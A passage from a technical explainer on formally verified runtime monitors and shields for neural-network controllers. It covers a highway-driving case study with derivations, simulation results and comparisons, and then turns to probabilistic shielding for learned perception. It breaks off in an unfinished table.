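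They prove that the new program refines the old one, meaning that the old program can also reach every state the new one can. If no run of the old program leads to a crash, no run of the new one does either, so they don't repeat the safety proof for this controller.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and idling requires a gap of 25 metres. At a gap of 30 metres, the new controller can idle, and so can the old one, because it may choose any acceleration that meets the condition. At a gap of 20 metres, the test discards every run in which the new controller selects idling, so the old controller has no idling run to match. The new controller can still brake, which the old one also allows.

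The remaining technical difference is that the old program never changes the scores, so it can't reach a state in which they have new values. Prebet and colleagues therefore add three statements at its start that give the scores arbitrary values, which can match their final values. This doesn't affect safety because the scores don't appear in the safety condition.

Proving the refinement took about 7 seconds of computing time for the controllers and the complete models together. After that, the safety proof for the network's model took only 1.2 seconds, compared with 14.7 seconds for the original model.

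### What the derived formulas mention

ModelPlex now derives a controller monitor from the network's model. To use it, Prebet and colleagues rely on a result by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A network may replace the control envelope if its decision passes the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the model's invariant:

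for all hidden values: invariant → monitor

The network may do anything in other states, because a system that starts safely never reaches them. To make "replace" precise, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a hybrid program that behaves exactly like it. If the condition holds, this program refines the envelope, so the safety proof carries over. That proof covers trips of any length, even though the condition constrains only single decisions.

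The hidden values are a problem because both formulas contain several of them. The invariant needs the clocks and the old acceleration because the loop can repeat in the middle of a cycle, when the ego car is committed to its last action. With r = tₑ + T − t for the longest time until the next decision, it requires for most actions

gap > L + vₑ²/(2b) − vₒ²/(2B) + (1 + aₑ/b)·(vₑ·r + aₑ·r²/2).

This is the distance condition with the remaining time in place of T, much like the tank's invariant for readings between two decisions. The controller monitor adds the new acceleration aₑ⁺ and the new decision time tₑ⁺, which the controller model writes.

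| Variable | Meaning | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| tₑ⁺ | time of the new decision | the surrounding software sets it to t |
| aₑ⁺ | acceleration after the decision | the chosen action determines its value or range |
| t, tₑ | current time, time of the last decision | the condition covers every permitted value |
| aₑ | acceleration before the decision | the condition covers every permitted value |
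| aₒ | acceleration of the car ahead | the condition covers every permitted value |

The new decision time, tₑ⁺, is the easiest to remove. If the software is known to record the time correctly, the monitor's requirement that tₑ⁺ = t is always true and can be dropped. Without that assumption, the condition above could never hold, because it would have to hold for every value of tₑ⁺, including wrong ones.

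The new acceleration is 0 if the network idles. If the network accelerates, Prebet and colleagues follow the official specification and use the single value A. This is also the cautious choice for a car behind another, since a weaker acceleration needs less room. If the network brakes, the value may lie anywhere between −B and −b, but the monitor accepts every value in that range, so the check does not require the exact value.

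### From "for every time" to "if there is a time"

After these two steps, the monitor mentions only the network's inputs, its outputs and some constants. The old clock values and accelerations are left in the invariant, where a simple rule of logic applies:

```
for all t: (invariant(t) → monitor)
(there is a t with invariant(t)) → monitor
```

The two lines mean the same because each is false only if the monitor fails while the invariant holds for at least one t. Similarly, "for every hour of the night, if it rained in that hour, the street is wet this morning" means the same as "if it rained in some hour of the night, the street is wet this morning".

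The rule works only because the right-hand side doesn't depend on t. In "for every hour, if it rained in that hour, the street was wet in that hour", the final "that hour" refers to nothing once the hour is removed. The clock therefore has to be removed from the monitor first.

The remaining step is to find when some combination of times and accelerations satisfies the invariant. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second, that b, B and A are all 5 metres per second squared, and that T is 1 second and L is 5 metres.

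| Last action | Time left until the next decision | Gap must be above |
|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 1 s | 50 m |
| accelerate | 0.5 s | 26.25 m |
| idle | 1 s | 25 m |
| idle | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| brake | any | 5 m |
| any | none | 5 m |

At a gap of 20 metres, the invariant holds if the ego car has been braking, or if it has been idling and half a second is left, but not if it has been accelerating and half a second is left. The network can't distinguish these cases because it reads only the positions and speeds. It must therefore make a safe decision whenever at least one combination of acceleration and remaining time satisfies the invariant.

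The smallest number in the table is 5, and no other permitted combination gives a smaller one, because the extra room for waiting is never negative. In general, a fitting combination exists exactly when

gap > L + vₑ²/(2b) − vₒ²/(2B),

together with the speed limits and a gap of at least L. This is the simplified invariant. It means that the ego car can still avoid a crash by braking now, and a computer can evaluate it from the network's inputs.

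On the highway, covering every possible time gives the loosest version of the invariant, because the invariant is the "if" part of a condition. The network therefore has to decide safely in more states. For the tank without a clock, doing so gave the strictest version, because the tank's computer checked the invariant itself and raised an alarm if it failed.

### Not the same as explaining a reading

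Mitsch and Platzer's monitor for the circling aircraft also contained a "there is", for the unmeasured turn rate. It accepted a step if at least one permitted turn rate explained the new position. On the highway, the requirement applies if there is at least one suitable value. Greater uncertainty about a hidden value therefore makes the aircraft monitor accept more readings, but makes the highway requirement apply in more states.

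Confusing the time since the last decision with the time until the next one would be dangerous. Suppose a monitor accepted idling whenever there was some time until the next decision that made it safe. At a gap of 20 metres, it would accept idling because doing so for half a second requires only 15 metres. But the next decision may be a full second away, and idling for that long requires 25 metres. The two times need opposite treatment. The condition has to hold whatever the time since the last decision was, and the action has to be safe whatever the time until the next one will be. The distance condition ensures this safety by using the longest time, T.

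Unlike the aircraft monitor, the highway monitor also does not compare successive readings. It evaluates each decision from the current positions and speeds, without checking whether the cars reached them in a way the model allows.

### Lemma 2 and its price

Lemma 2 in the paper states that the simplification is correct in a given context:

context → ( (simplified invariant → simplified monitor) ↔ (invariant → monitor) )

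The right-hand side is the original condition with all its hidden values. The context collects what the proof takes for granted about the software and the road:

```
  the winning score determines aₑ⁺     /* brake: −B to −b, idle: 0, accelerate: A */
∧ tₑ⁺ = t                              /* the software notes the decision time */
∧ tₑ ≤ t ≤ tₑ + T                      /* the last decision is at most T old */
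∧ xₑ + L ≤ xₒ                          /* the ego car is behind the other */
∧ 0 < b ≤ B, and A, T, L, V > 0        /* the constants make sense */
```

The double arrow means that a network satisfies the simplified condition exactly when it satisfies the original one. The safety guarantee therefore applies to any network that satisfies the simplified condition, and the simplification causes no extra rejections. In states that satisfy the context and the simplified invariant, the two monitors also agree on every decision. The same short formula therefore works for checking a network before it drives and for monitoring it on the road.

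The proof in KeYmaera X took about 105 seconds, of which quantifier elimination took 71. All the other proofs for the highway, including the safety proofs for both orders of the cars, took about 75 seconds together. The script that guides the prover is also more than twice as long as any of the others. But an engineer has to run the proof only once, because b, B, A, T, L and V are symbols in it, and another car with the same three actions needs only different numbers for them.

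Prebet and colleagues used assumptions about the software to state which new accelerations and clock values were possible, rather than deriving them with the solver. This replaced much of the quantifier elimination that the ground robot had needed and left only the invariant's hidden values to eliminate.

### The finished monitor in numbers

With D for the room needed when braking immediately, L + vₑ²/(2b) − vₒ²/(2B), the simplified monitor comes down to three lines:

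```
  the network brakes
∨ the network idles        ∧ gap > D + vₑ·T
∨ the network accelerates  ∧ gap > D + (1 + A/b)·(vₑ·T + A·T²/2)
```

The printed version is longer. It still contains a term multiplied by 0/b and two cases that can never occur, including one in which a car accelerates yet stops within the cycle. "Simplified" means that variables have been eliminated, not that the formula has been made easier to read.

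For two cars at 20 metres per second, with the same constants as before, D is 5 metres. The network may always brake, may idle if the gap is above 25 metres and may accelerate if it is above 50. If the car ahead brakes fully, it stops after 40 metres. An ego car that idles for one second covers 20 metres and then needs 40 to stop, so an initial gap of 25 metres shrinks to 25 + 40 − 60 = 5, which is one car length. If the ego car accelerates instead, it covers 22.5 metres and then needs 62.5 to stop from 25 metres per second, so a gap of 50 metres also shrinks to 5.

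The limits change considerably with the circumstances:

| Situation | Brake immediately (D) | Idle | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 20 m/s | 5 m | 25 m | 50 m |
| Same, but decisions every 0.5 s | 5 m | 15 m | 26.3 m |
| Same, but b = 4 and B = 8 | 30 m | 50 m | 80.6 m |
| Car ahead at 10 m/s | 35 m | 55 m | 80 m |
| Car ahead at 30 m/s | none | none | none |

"None" means that the formula adds nothing to the basic requirement that the cars don't overlap. In the third row, braking is uncertain, so the ego car has to assume that its own brakes are weak and those of the car ahead are strong. Idling therefore takes twice as much room as with equal brakes.

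The limit for idling is lower than in some other models because the condition takes into account the action the network has chosen. Strauss and Mitsch formalized Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for self-driving cars. Its safe distance assumes that the car behind accelerates as hard as possible during the whole reaction time, whatever it actually does. For two cars at 20 metres per second, with one car length added, the safe distance is 50 metres. A follower that gets closer must brake under those rules, whereas the highway monitor lets the network hold its speed until the gap falls to 25 metres, and so overrides it less often.

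The monitor is still stricter than necessary near the speed limit. If V is 40 metres per second and both cars travel at 40, accelerating has no effect, so it needs only the 45 metres that idling requires. But the distance condition doesn't use V, so the monitor requires 90 metres.

The monitor accepts braking in every state, which makes the fallback controller trivial, but also means that accepted braking isn't always safe. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead at 15 metres per second while the ego car travels at 20. D is then 22.5 metres, so braking can't guarantee that the cars stay apart. The monitor still accepts braking because it assumes that the simplified invariant holds. The computer can check that assumption with the same readings, and Prebet and colleagues do so in the shield version of their system. If the car had cut in 30 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, the jump would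 have done no harm, since the new state satisfies the invariant and the monitor doesn't depend on past states.

### Assumptions that nothing checks on the road

A monitor that omits a variable also cannot detect when that variable has an unexpected value. The table shows what happens if an assumption fails while both cars appear to travel at 20 metres per second. In every row, the monitor permits idling at distances above 25 metres.

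| What is wrong | Gap that idling really needs | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The next decision comes after 1.5 s instead of 1 | 35 m | a stored time for each decision |
| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 35 m | the ego car's speed after braking |
| The car gains 0.5 m/s² downhill while idling | 27.3 m | the ego car's speed after idling |
| The car ahead can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 5 | 31.7 m | the other car's speed after it brakes hard |
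| The car ahead travels at 18 m/s, not 20 | 32.6 m | a second sensor |

The first row results from the missing clock. The context assumption is that the last decision is at most T old, but neither the network nor the simplified monitor can test this. As with the tank, the guarantee therefore depends on the scheduler or a separate timer.

The next two rows concern the link between the chosen action and its physical effect. The model allows braking of any strength from b to B, but idling must produce exactly zero acceleration. The proof does not apply if braking is weaker than b. The software may also contain a bug, such as swapping two of the scores. The monitor would then accept "brake" while the car accelerates.

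A model monitor could detect some of these faults. For example, a car that brakes from 20 metres per second for one second should slow to 15 or less, so a reading of 16 would show that the brakes are too weak. Prebet and colleagues first used such a monitor in their shield, but the simulator deviated from the model so often that the monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced it with the check of the simplified invariant, which detects weak brakes only once the gap is too small, when even brakes of the assumed strength might not prevent a crash.

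The last row is a sensor error, which the highway model does not allow for. The model squares the speed of the car ahead, so an error of 2 metres per second removes 7.6 metres of room at this speed. An engineer could use the worst case compatible with the readings: the lowest speed for the car ahead, the highest speed for the ego car and the smallest gap. For the guarantee to carry over from one decision to the next, the model would also have to be contraction-safe, which requires a new proof.

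## The highway network tested: monitoring, shielding and verification compared

The finished highway monitor is a short formula over the network's inputs and scores. Prebet and colleagues use it in three ways. Two of these uses correct the network's decisions while the car is driving, and the third checks in advance whether the network could ever make a decision that needs correcting.

### One formula, three uses

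Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, with the same constants as before. The monitor permits idling, which needs a gap of 25 metres, but not accelerating, which needs 50. The network gives braking a score of 1, idling 3 and accelerating 4.

On its own, the network accelerates. An overriding monitor, as in VeriPhy, rejects this and brakes, because braking is the fallback. A shield, as in Justified Speculative Control, rules out accelerating and picks the best-scoring action that remains, so the car idles. At a gap of 20 metres, the monitor also rules out idling, so both versions brake.

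The third use is to search for a state in which the simplified invariant holds but the network's choice violates the monitor. If no such state exists, the network can drive without a monitor. This is especially useful if there is no obvious fallback, or if the network outputs a continuous value, so there is no list of alternatives. But the search needs the network's weights, can take hours, and has to be repeated after any retraining.

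### VerSAILLE and NCubeV

VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes) is the name that Teuber and colleagues give to their method for carrying a dL safety proof over to a network. A verifier has to show that no input satisfies

invariant ∧ ¬monitor

when the network computes the outputs. It doesn't have to calculate how the cars move, because the dL proof has already covered that for trips of any length. Tools that analyse the network and the motion together usually cover only a fixed period of time.

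Most network verifiers can't be used to answer this question because they work with linear conditions. The highway network consists of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, so a verifier can divide the inputs into flat-sided regions and check a linear condition in each. But the highway monitor contains braking distances, which grow with the square of the speed, so the boundary between safe and unsafe decisions is curved. The monitor also combines its conditions with "and" and "or" in ways that the verifiers' standard input format doesn't allow.

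NCubeV, Teuber and colleagues' tool, splits the question into parts that an ordinary verifier can handle:

```
enclose each curve between straight lines
divide the inputs into pieces with simple conditions
let an ordinary verifier search each piece
check every suspicious region against the exact curve
```

For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 90 metres from 30. A straight line between these points gives 65 metres at a speed of 25, but the true distance is 62.5. If the network's decision leaves 64 metres, the ordinary verifier reports a possible violation and the exact check rules it out.

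The exact check is computationally feasible because the network is linear within each region, so the only unknowns are its inputs. Dividing the inputs carefully also reduces the number of queries. For a set of aircraft networks, NCubeV produced about 19,000 queries, whereas multiplying out the conditions could have produced 39 trillion.

Those networks, each with 270 neurons, produce advice for pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Teuber and colleagues checked eight cases, one for each possible previous piece of advice, with the other aircraft in level flight. NCubeV proved two of them safe in about 20 minutes each, though the analysis ignored the advice "clear of conflict". One of these proofs required the exact check. In the other six cases, NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with unsafe advice. In one example, the advice is first to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft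 come dangerously close six seconds later.

VerSAILLE's proof treats the network as an exact function of real numbers, but a chip rounds its results. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that even tiny errors can make a proved envelope unsafe. In their example, a robot can only stand still or drive towards a wall. If it is already touching the wall and moves at 0.01 when commanded to move at 0, it collides. Braking earlier only delays the collision. A robot that can reverse can command −0.01 and stay safe. They found the same weakness in an earlier envelope for cruise control and repaired it. Their method then proves a network safe for every error up to a chosen bound and generates chip code whose rounding stays within that bound. The bound can also cover sensor and actuator errors, so the method applies to hidden quantities too.

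### A "brake" action that can accelerate

The ABZ case study came with trained networks and a simulator, highway-env. Prebet and colleagues could not use the networks because their actions didn't match the written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, as configured for these networks, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car accelerates.

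The monitor always permits braking, so it would have accepted this acceleration at any distance. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to actions that set the acceleration directly and trained a new network with two layers of 256 neurons. Their results are therefore for this network, not the ones supplied with the case study.

### The simulations

They tested the new network alone, with the overriding monitor and with the shield, in 1,000 simulated runs. Every run started in a state that satisfied the invariant, so braking could still prevent a crash. In ordinary traffic, the car ahead followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard model from research on traffic jams. In a second environment, it made an emergency stop, and the ego car could brake only with the guaranteed minimum strength b. The table, which Prebet and colleagues presented in a talk, gives the average reward and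 the share of runs that ended in a crash:

| Environment | Network alone | Overriding monitor | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 5.44, 99.6% crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

With a braking car ahead, the network on its own crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It had learned in traffic where the cars ahead rarely braked hard and its own brakes always worked at full strength, so training did little to teach it to keep a larger distance. Its reward was probably low because the crashes ended the runs early.

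The monitor and the shield prevented all of these crashes without retraining. In ordinary traffic, overriding reduced the reward by about 5 percent, while the shield did not reduce it. The shield idled in 6.3 percent of time steps, and the overriding version never idled. An overriding monitor lets permitted idling through, so the network probably never ranked idling first when it was permitted. The shield could still use idling as a second choice. When the car ahead makes an emergency stop, there are usually few actions to choose from, which may be why both versions earned the same reward in that situation.

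The tests used a Python version of the overriding monitor, without VeriPhy's verified machine code.

### Unsafe decisions that don't cause a crash

The network had no crashes when tested in ordinary traffic, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network's decision violates the monitor. Prebet and colleagues started simulations from an example in each region. They found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when a car ahead braked hard.

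A violation doesn't always lead to a crash. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 40 metres apart, and the network accelerates the ego car. If the car ahead brakes fully, the ego car can no longer stop in time. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap after one second is 37.5 metres and the ego car needs only 27.5 to brake safely, so it can still avoid a crash. The monitor rejects the decision in both cases because nobody knows in advance what the other driver will do.

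Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network under harder conditions. Eighty percent of the runs started in states that satisfied the invariant, and at each decision a car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons, since verification time can grow exponentially with network size. They assumed that the controlled car's brakes always work at full strength.

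This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead and earned an average reward of 16.08. Part of the improvement over the first network may come from the stronger brakes. The verification still failed:

| Network | Cars in the analysis | Time | Unsafe regions | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, car ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3.6 hours | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
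| Second | 2 to 5 | 1.9 hours | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

### Why the tests and the verification disagree

Both results for the second network are correct because they measure different things. The 1,000 runs started from randomly drawn states. If the true crash rate from such states were 0.3 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no crashes in 1,000 runs. The test therefore supports the claim that crashes are rare from randomly drawn states, but it gives no information about states that the random draw hardly ever produces.

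NCubeV searches all states that satisfy the invariant and the traffic assumptions, however unlikely. The safety theorem allows any of these as a starting state, so a single counterexample refutes the claim that the network is always safe. Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator draws its starting states from only a small part of this set.

The verification simulations started in states that the verifier had already flagged as dangerous, so their crash numbers are not crash rates. The numbers also don't show that the second network is worse than the first. The second network's analysis included more cars, and regions can be large or tiny, so the number of regions doesn't measure how much of the road is unsafe.

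Teuber and colleagues found the same problem in a network that steered an airship. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail. Learning from average reward does little to prepare a network for events that almost never occur in training.

A successful verification of the highway network would also have been limited by an assumption about traffic with more than two cars. Prebet and colleagues assumed that each car ahead of the ego car is slower than the next one in front of it. This rules out collisions among the other cars, which could stop the car ahead more abruptly than braking could.

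### Crashes caused by coarse time steps

In the simulations of the second network, 181 of the dangerous starts in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead led to a crash even if the ego car braked immediately, an outcome the proof rules out.

The simulator caused this by moving the cars in small time steps and treating their speed as constant during each step (the Euler method). A braking car slows down during the step, so the simulated car travels too far.

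Suppose the ego car travels at 30 metres per second and the car ahead at 10, with a gap of 85.5 metres between them. If both brake at 5 metres per second squared, they need 90 and 10 metres to stop, which leaves a gap of 5.5 metres, just over a car length. In a simulation with ten steps per second, they travel 91.5 and 10.5 metres, and the final gap of 4.5 metres counts as a crash. With 100 steps per second, the final gap is 5.4 metres, which does not count as a crash.

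Prebet and colleagues found that finer steps removed these false crashes but that almost all of the crashes caused by the network's own decisions remained. The network therefore does make dangerous decisions, although a few of the counted crashes are false.

### What the invariant check gives up

The simulator deviated from the model so often that the shield in these tests checked the simplified invariant instead of running a model monitor. This check shows that braking would still prevent a crash if both cars follow the model from now on, but it gives no evidence that they have followed it so far.

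Suppose the ego car travels at 25 metres per second behind a car at 20, and a sensor fault freezes the measured gap at 60 metres. Under the model, the gap has to shrink by about 5 metres per second, so a model monitor would raise an alarm after the first second. The invariant requires only 27.5 metres, so its check passes every time. The controller monitor keeps letting the car idle because idling requires only 52.5 metres. After seven seconds the real gap is 25 metres, and braking may no longer be enough.

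If the invariant check fails, the shield stops restricting the network, even though the car may then be in more danger. Even a harmless deviation can switch the shield off. The simulator sometimes produced speeds slightly below zero or above the speed limit, so Prebet and colleagues had to widen the permitted range to keep the shield running.

They write that the monitor and the shield provably avoid the crashes. This is true of the model, but for the simulator the absence of crashes is a test result, because the coarse time steps can produce a crash even when the car brakes from a state that satisfies the invariant.

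### Other teams' solutions

Other entries to the ABZ challenge also put a safety layer around the networks, but their proofs about the motion are weaker or missing. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues override the network with "slower" whenever the gap is below the safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They tested this on the networks supplied with the case study, including "adversarial" ones that had learned to cause collisions.

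Without the safety layer, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, compared with one of 800 with it. The adversarial networks crashed in every run without the layer, accounting for 200 of those 210 crashes. The ordinary single-lane network never crashed, so the safety layer mainly affected how far its car travelled. With a rule that also made the car speed up when the road was clear, the car covered 1.44 kilometres in 100 seconds instead of 0.97. With an extremely cautious rule, it covered only 80 metres, because the rule braked until no other car was in sight and the network slows down when it detects no other car, so the car stopped.

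The one remaining crash happened on a three-lane road because of a hidden car. The software receives only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the next car in the ego car's lane became visible only as the ego car overtook a vehicle in another lane. The ego car made one decision per second and reacted too late. Deciding twice per second prevented the crash in further tests but didn't make the hidden car visible earlier. The highway monitor of Prebet and colleagues would have the same problem, since it can't check the distance to a car that is missing from its inputs.

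Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their software outputs "slower" when the distance is too small, but not that "slower" prevents a crash. If their simulator used the supplied configuration, the command could accelerate the car at first, although repeating it would soon lower the target speed.

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) built a shield that checks the network's actions from best to worst and takes the first one that passes. A model checker looks ahead only to the next decision, and an action passes if the time to collision with any vehicle stays at or above two seconds. They report that the shield prevented collisions with little loss of efficiency.

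Looking one cycle ahead is enough only if some action will still be safe in the next cycle. An invariant guarantees this, but the two-second rule does not. Suppose a car at 40 metres per second is 65 metres behind one travelling at a constant 10. At these speeds, they would collide after 2.2 seconds, so the rule is satisfied. But if the rear car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 90 metres to slow to the other car's speed without hitting it, so a crash is already unavoidable.

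*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) uses statistical model checking to analyse how well a hand-written driving controller withstands disturbances. This method estimates robustness from many simulated runs, so it can miss rare states that an exhaustive search would find, as can the 1,000 test runs.

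## Learned perception and falsified readings: monitoring without a fixed error bound

The monitors for the tank and the aircraft allow for sensor error through a fixed bound, Δ. No useful Δ exists for a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images, because it typically fails by reporting a clear road when an obstacle is 10 metres ahead. A Δ large enough to cover that error would span the camera's whole range, and a controller that allowed for it would never let the vehicle move.

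Engineers can still measure how often the network fails by running it on images for which they know the right answer. They might find that it misses 10 percent of nearby obstacles. To use such error rates, a monitor needs a model with probabilities, which the hybrid programs in the earlier sections lack. The usual choice is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of each reading given the state. The controller receives only the readings, not the state.

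*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) treats the camera and the network as a single sensor, because modelling every image a runway could produce is extremely difficult. The drawback is a coarser description of the motion. In the main example, an aircraft taxis along a centreline, and the model has only five sideways positions, three headings and one failure state. The paper's guarantees apply to this finite model, and extending them to continuous motion would take a separate proof.

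### Possible states and probable states

Suppose an obstacle is either near or far from a robot, near has a probability of 0.2, and the detector is right 90 percent of the time in both cases. The detector now reads "far". Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

```
near, but misread:        0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
far, and read correctly:  0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
near, given "far":        0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) = 0.027
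```

The belief is the probability of each hidden state, given the readings and actions so far. After each action, the monitor predicts how the belief changes, then corrects it with the next reading. If driving on for one step brings a far obstacle near with probability 0.1, the probability that the obstacle is near rises from 0.027 to 0.124. A second "far" reading then lowers it to 0.016.

A set-based monitor tracks only which states are still possible. It needs no error rates, and if the model is right, the set always includes the true state. But because the detector sometimes reads "far" when the obstacle is near, no number of "far" readings can rule out "near". A robot that may drive only when no obstacle can be near therefore never drives.

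The belief lets the robot drive at a small, known risk only if the model's probabilities are right. The model assumes that each reading depends only on the current state, so errors in successive images are independent. This is especially doubtful for cameras. Under this assumption, if nothing moves, ten "far" readings in a row would reduce the probability of "near" to less than one in ten billion. But the network may misclassify ten pictures of a grey box in front of a grey wall all for the same reason. An engineer could reduce this problem by adding "near but hard to see" as a separate state with its own error rate.

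### When some choices have no probability

Sometimes nobody can give a probability for what happens next, for example when it depends on another driver's decision. The monitor then has to account for every possible decision, and each may lead to a different belief.

The number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Suppose a second robot is in one of 20 corridors, all equally likely, and an unknown program decides for each corridor whether the robot waits at the near or the far end. The model has 41 states, one for the start and two for each corridor. But there are 2²⁰ combinations of decisions, and each gives a different belief. If the readings don't distinguish the two ends, the monitor has to track more than a million beliefs.

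A monitor can safely discard a belief that is an average of others, but none of these beliefs is such an average. In some models it also can't keep only the riskiest belief, because a later reading may make any of the others the riskiest. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe, because a state discarded this way may be the only one that explains the next reading.

A different algorithm avoids this growth by storing the readings instead of the beliefs:

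```
copy the model once for each reading so far
send every run that contradicts a reading back to the start
find the decisions that make danger most probable at the end
```

The second step has the same effect as repeating an experiment until it produces the recorded readings, so the result is the highest probability of danger given those readings. The last step is a linear program, and the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the model and the number of readings. However, the stored model gets larger with every reading, which is a disadvantage on a long trip. Tracking beliefs can be faster if the unknown decisions hardly affect the probabilities.

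If the model has no unknown decisions and no actions to choose, it is a hidden Markov model, and engineers can do the calculation before the system runs. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) turns such a model into a small automaton that follows one transition per reading. In the paper's toy example, a car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and the sensor can't tell the last two apart. After a dry reading and an icy one, the car is off the road with a probability of 1/10. A second icy reading raises this to 13/22, or about 59 percent. With an alarm threshold of 25 percent, the correct monitor for up to three readings raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row.

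No known algorithm can check every such automaton quickly, but the prototype of van der Maas and Junges produced monitors that are provably correct for 10²² different sequences of readings. "Correct" means that the alarm matches the calculated risk, so this monitor is correct when it raises no alarm at a calculated probability of 24 percent that the car is off the road.

### Shields built from smaller shields

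Set-based monitoring works better when readings can rule states out. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) includes a task in which a robot starts at one of several places in a maze and moves one or two squares at a time. The robot can't read its position, but it learns whether its current square is a trap, the exit or neither. The paper's shield tracks the squares where the robot could be and permits a move only if it wouldn't lead to a trap, now or later, from any of them.

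This requires knowing which moves and readings are possible, but not how probable they are. The difficulty is the number of possible sets of states. A maze model with 37 states has about 137 billion such sets, although the robot can encounter only some of them. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the maze into quadrants and compute a shield for each. Each quadrant's model also includes the squares just outside its border, so its shield can keep the robot from stepping into a trap there. The robot may make only moves that all the shields permit.

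| Task | States | Time for a single shield | Time for combined shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 16 by 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze, 20 by 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evading a faster robot, 8 by 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 by 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but their published state counts show a smaller increase. The largest model with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest with combined shields has 49,235, excluding one model that was too large to count.

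They prove that no sequence of permitted moves leads to a trap. In their tests, unshielded learners violated the safety requirement an average of 3,153 times during training, while shielded learners never did. After training, learners with combined shields succeeded in 95 percent of runs, compared with 40 percent for learners without a shield.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot always has a permitted move. Each quadrant's model treats the squares beyond its border as the end of the trip, so one shield may let the robot cross into a square where the next shield permits no move. Carr and colleagues reduce this risk by including arrivals from neighbouring quadrants when they compute each shield. The guarantee also fails if the model omits a move or reading that can occur. For a camera network, a complete model may have to include almost every misreading, in which case the readings hardly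 narrow the set of possible states.

### Error rates that are themselves uncertain

Using beliefs avoids this problem but requires error rates, which engineers can only estimate. If the detector is right on 90 of 100 test images, its true accuracy could easily be 85 percent. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use a Clopper–Pearson interval for each error rate, which contains the true rate with at least a chosen probability for any number of images. At 95 percent confidence, 90 correct answers out of 100 give an accuracy between about 82 and 95 percent, and 900 out of 1,000 give 88 to 92 percent. If a state has only ten test images and the detector reads them all correctly, its error rate for that state could still be as high as 31 percent.

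In the obstacle example, suppose the accuracy lies somewhere between 80 and 95 percent. After one "far" reading, the probability of near is then between 0.013 and 0.059 instead of exactly 0.027. The shield uses this range as follows:

```
in advance:    find the safe actions for each state, as if it were visible
at each step:  calculate the range of beliefs that fit the history
               permit an action if it is safe with probability β or more
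               for every belief in that range
```

Let β be 0.95, and suppose driving is safe only if the obstacle is far. If the accuracy is exactly 90 percent, driving is safe with probability 0.973, so the shield permits it. With the accuracy interval, the worst-case probability is 0.941, so the robot has to wait. If the robot reads "far" again and nothing has moved, the worst-case probability rises to 0.985 and the robot may drive.

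With only two states, the range is easy to calculate. With more states, the exact set of beliefs can develop exponentially many corners, much as in the corridor example. Scarbro and Mangal replace this set with lower and upper bounds on the probability of each state, which linear programs update after every reading. The bounds include some beliefs that no permitted error rates could produce, so the shield may block a safe action, but it never permits an action that the exact calculation would reject.

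The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. With a probability of at least λ, the test images were representative enough for all the intervals to contain the true error rates. If they do, the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

(β·γ)^H,

where γ is the lowest probability that a safe action keeps the system in the safe region for one step. Even if γ is 1 and β is 0.95, this is only 36 percent after 20 steps. A guarantee of 95 percent over the same period requires a β of about 0.997. By contrast, the fixed safety budget in Feng and colleagues' shield for trains keeps its guarantee from weakening as the run gets longer.

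Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on simulated systems, with a learned controller and 200 runs per setting. A run fails if the system becomes unsafe and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each method at the threshold with the fewest failures, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

| What the shield uses | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid with obstacles: failed | Grid with obstacles: stuck |
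|---|---|---|---|---|
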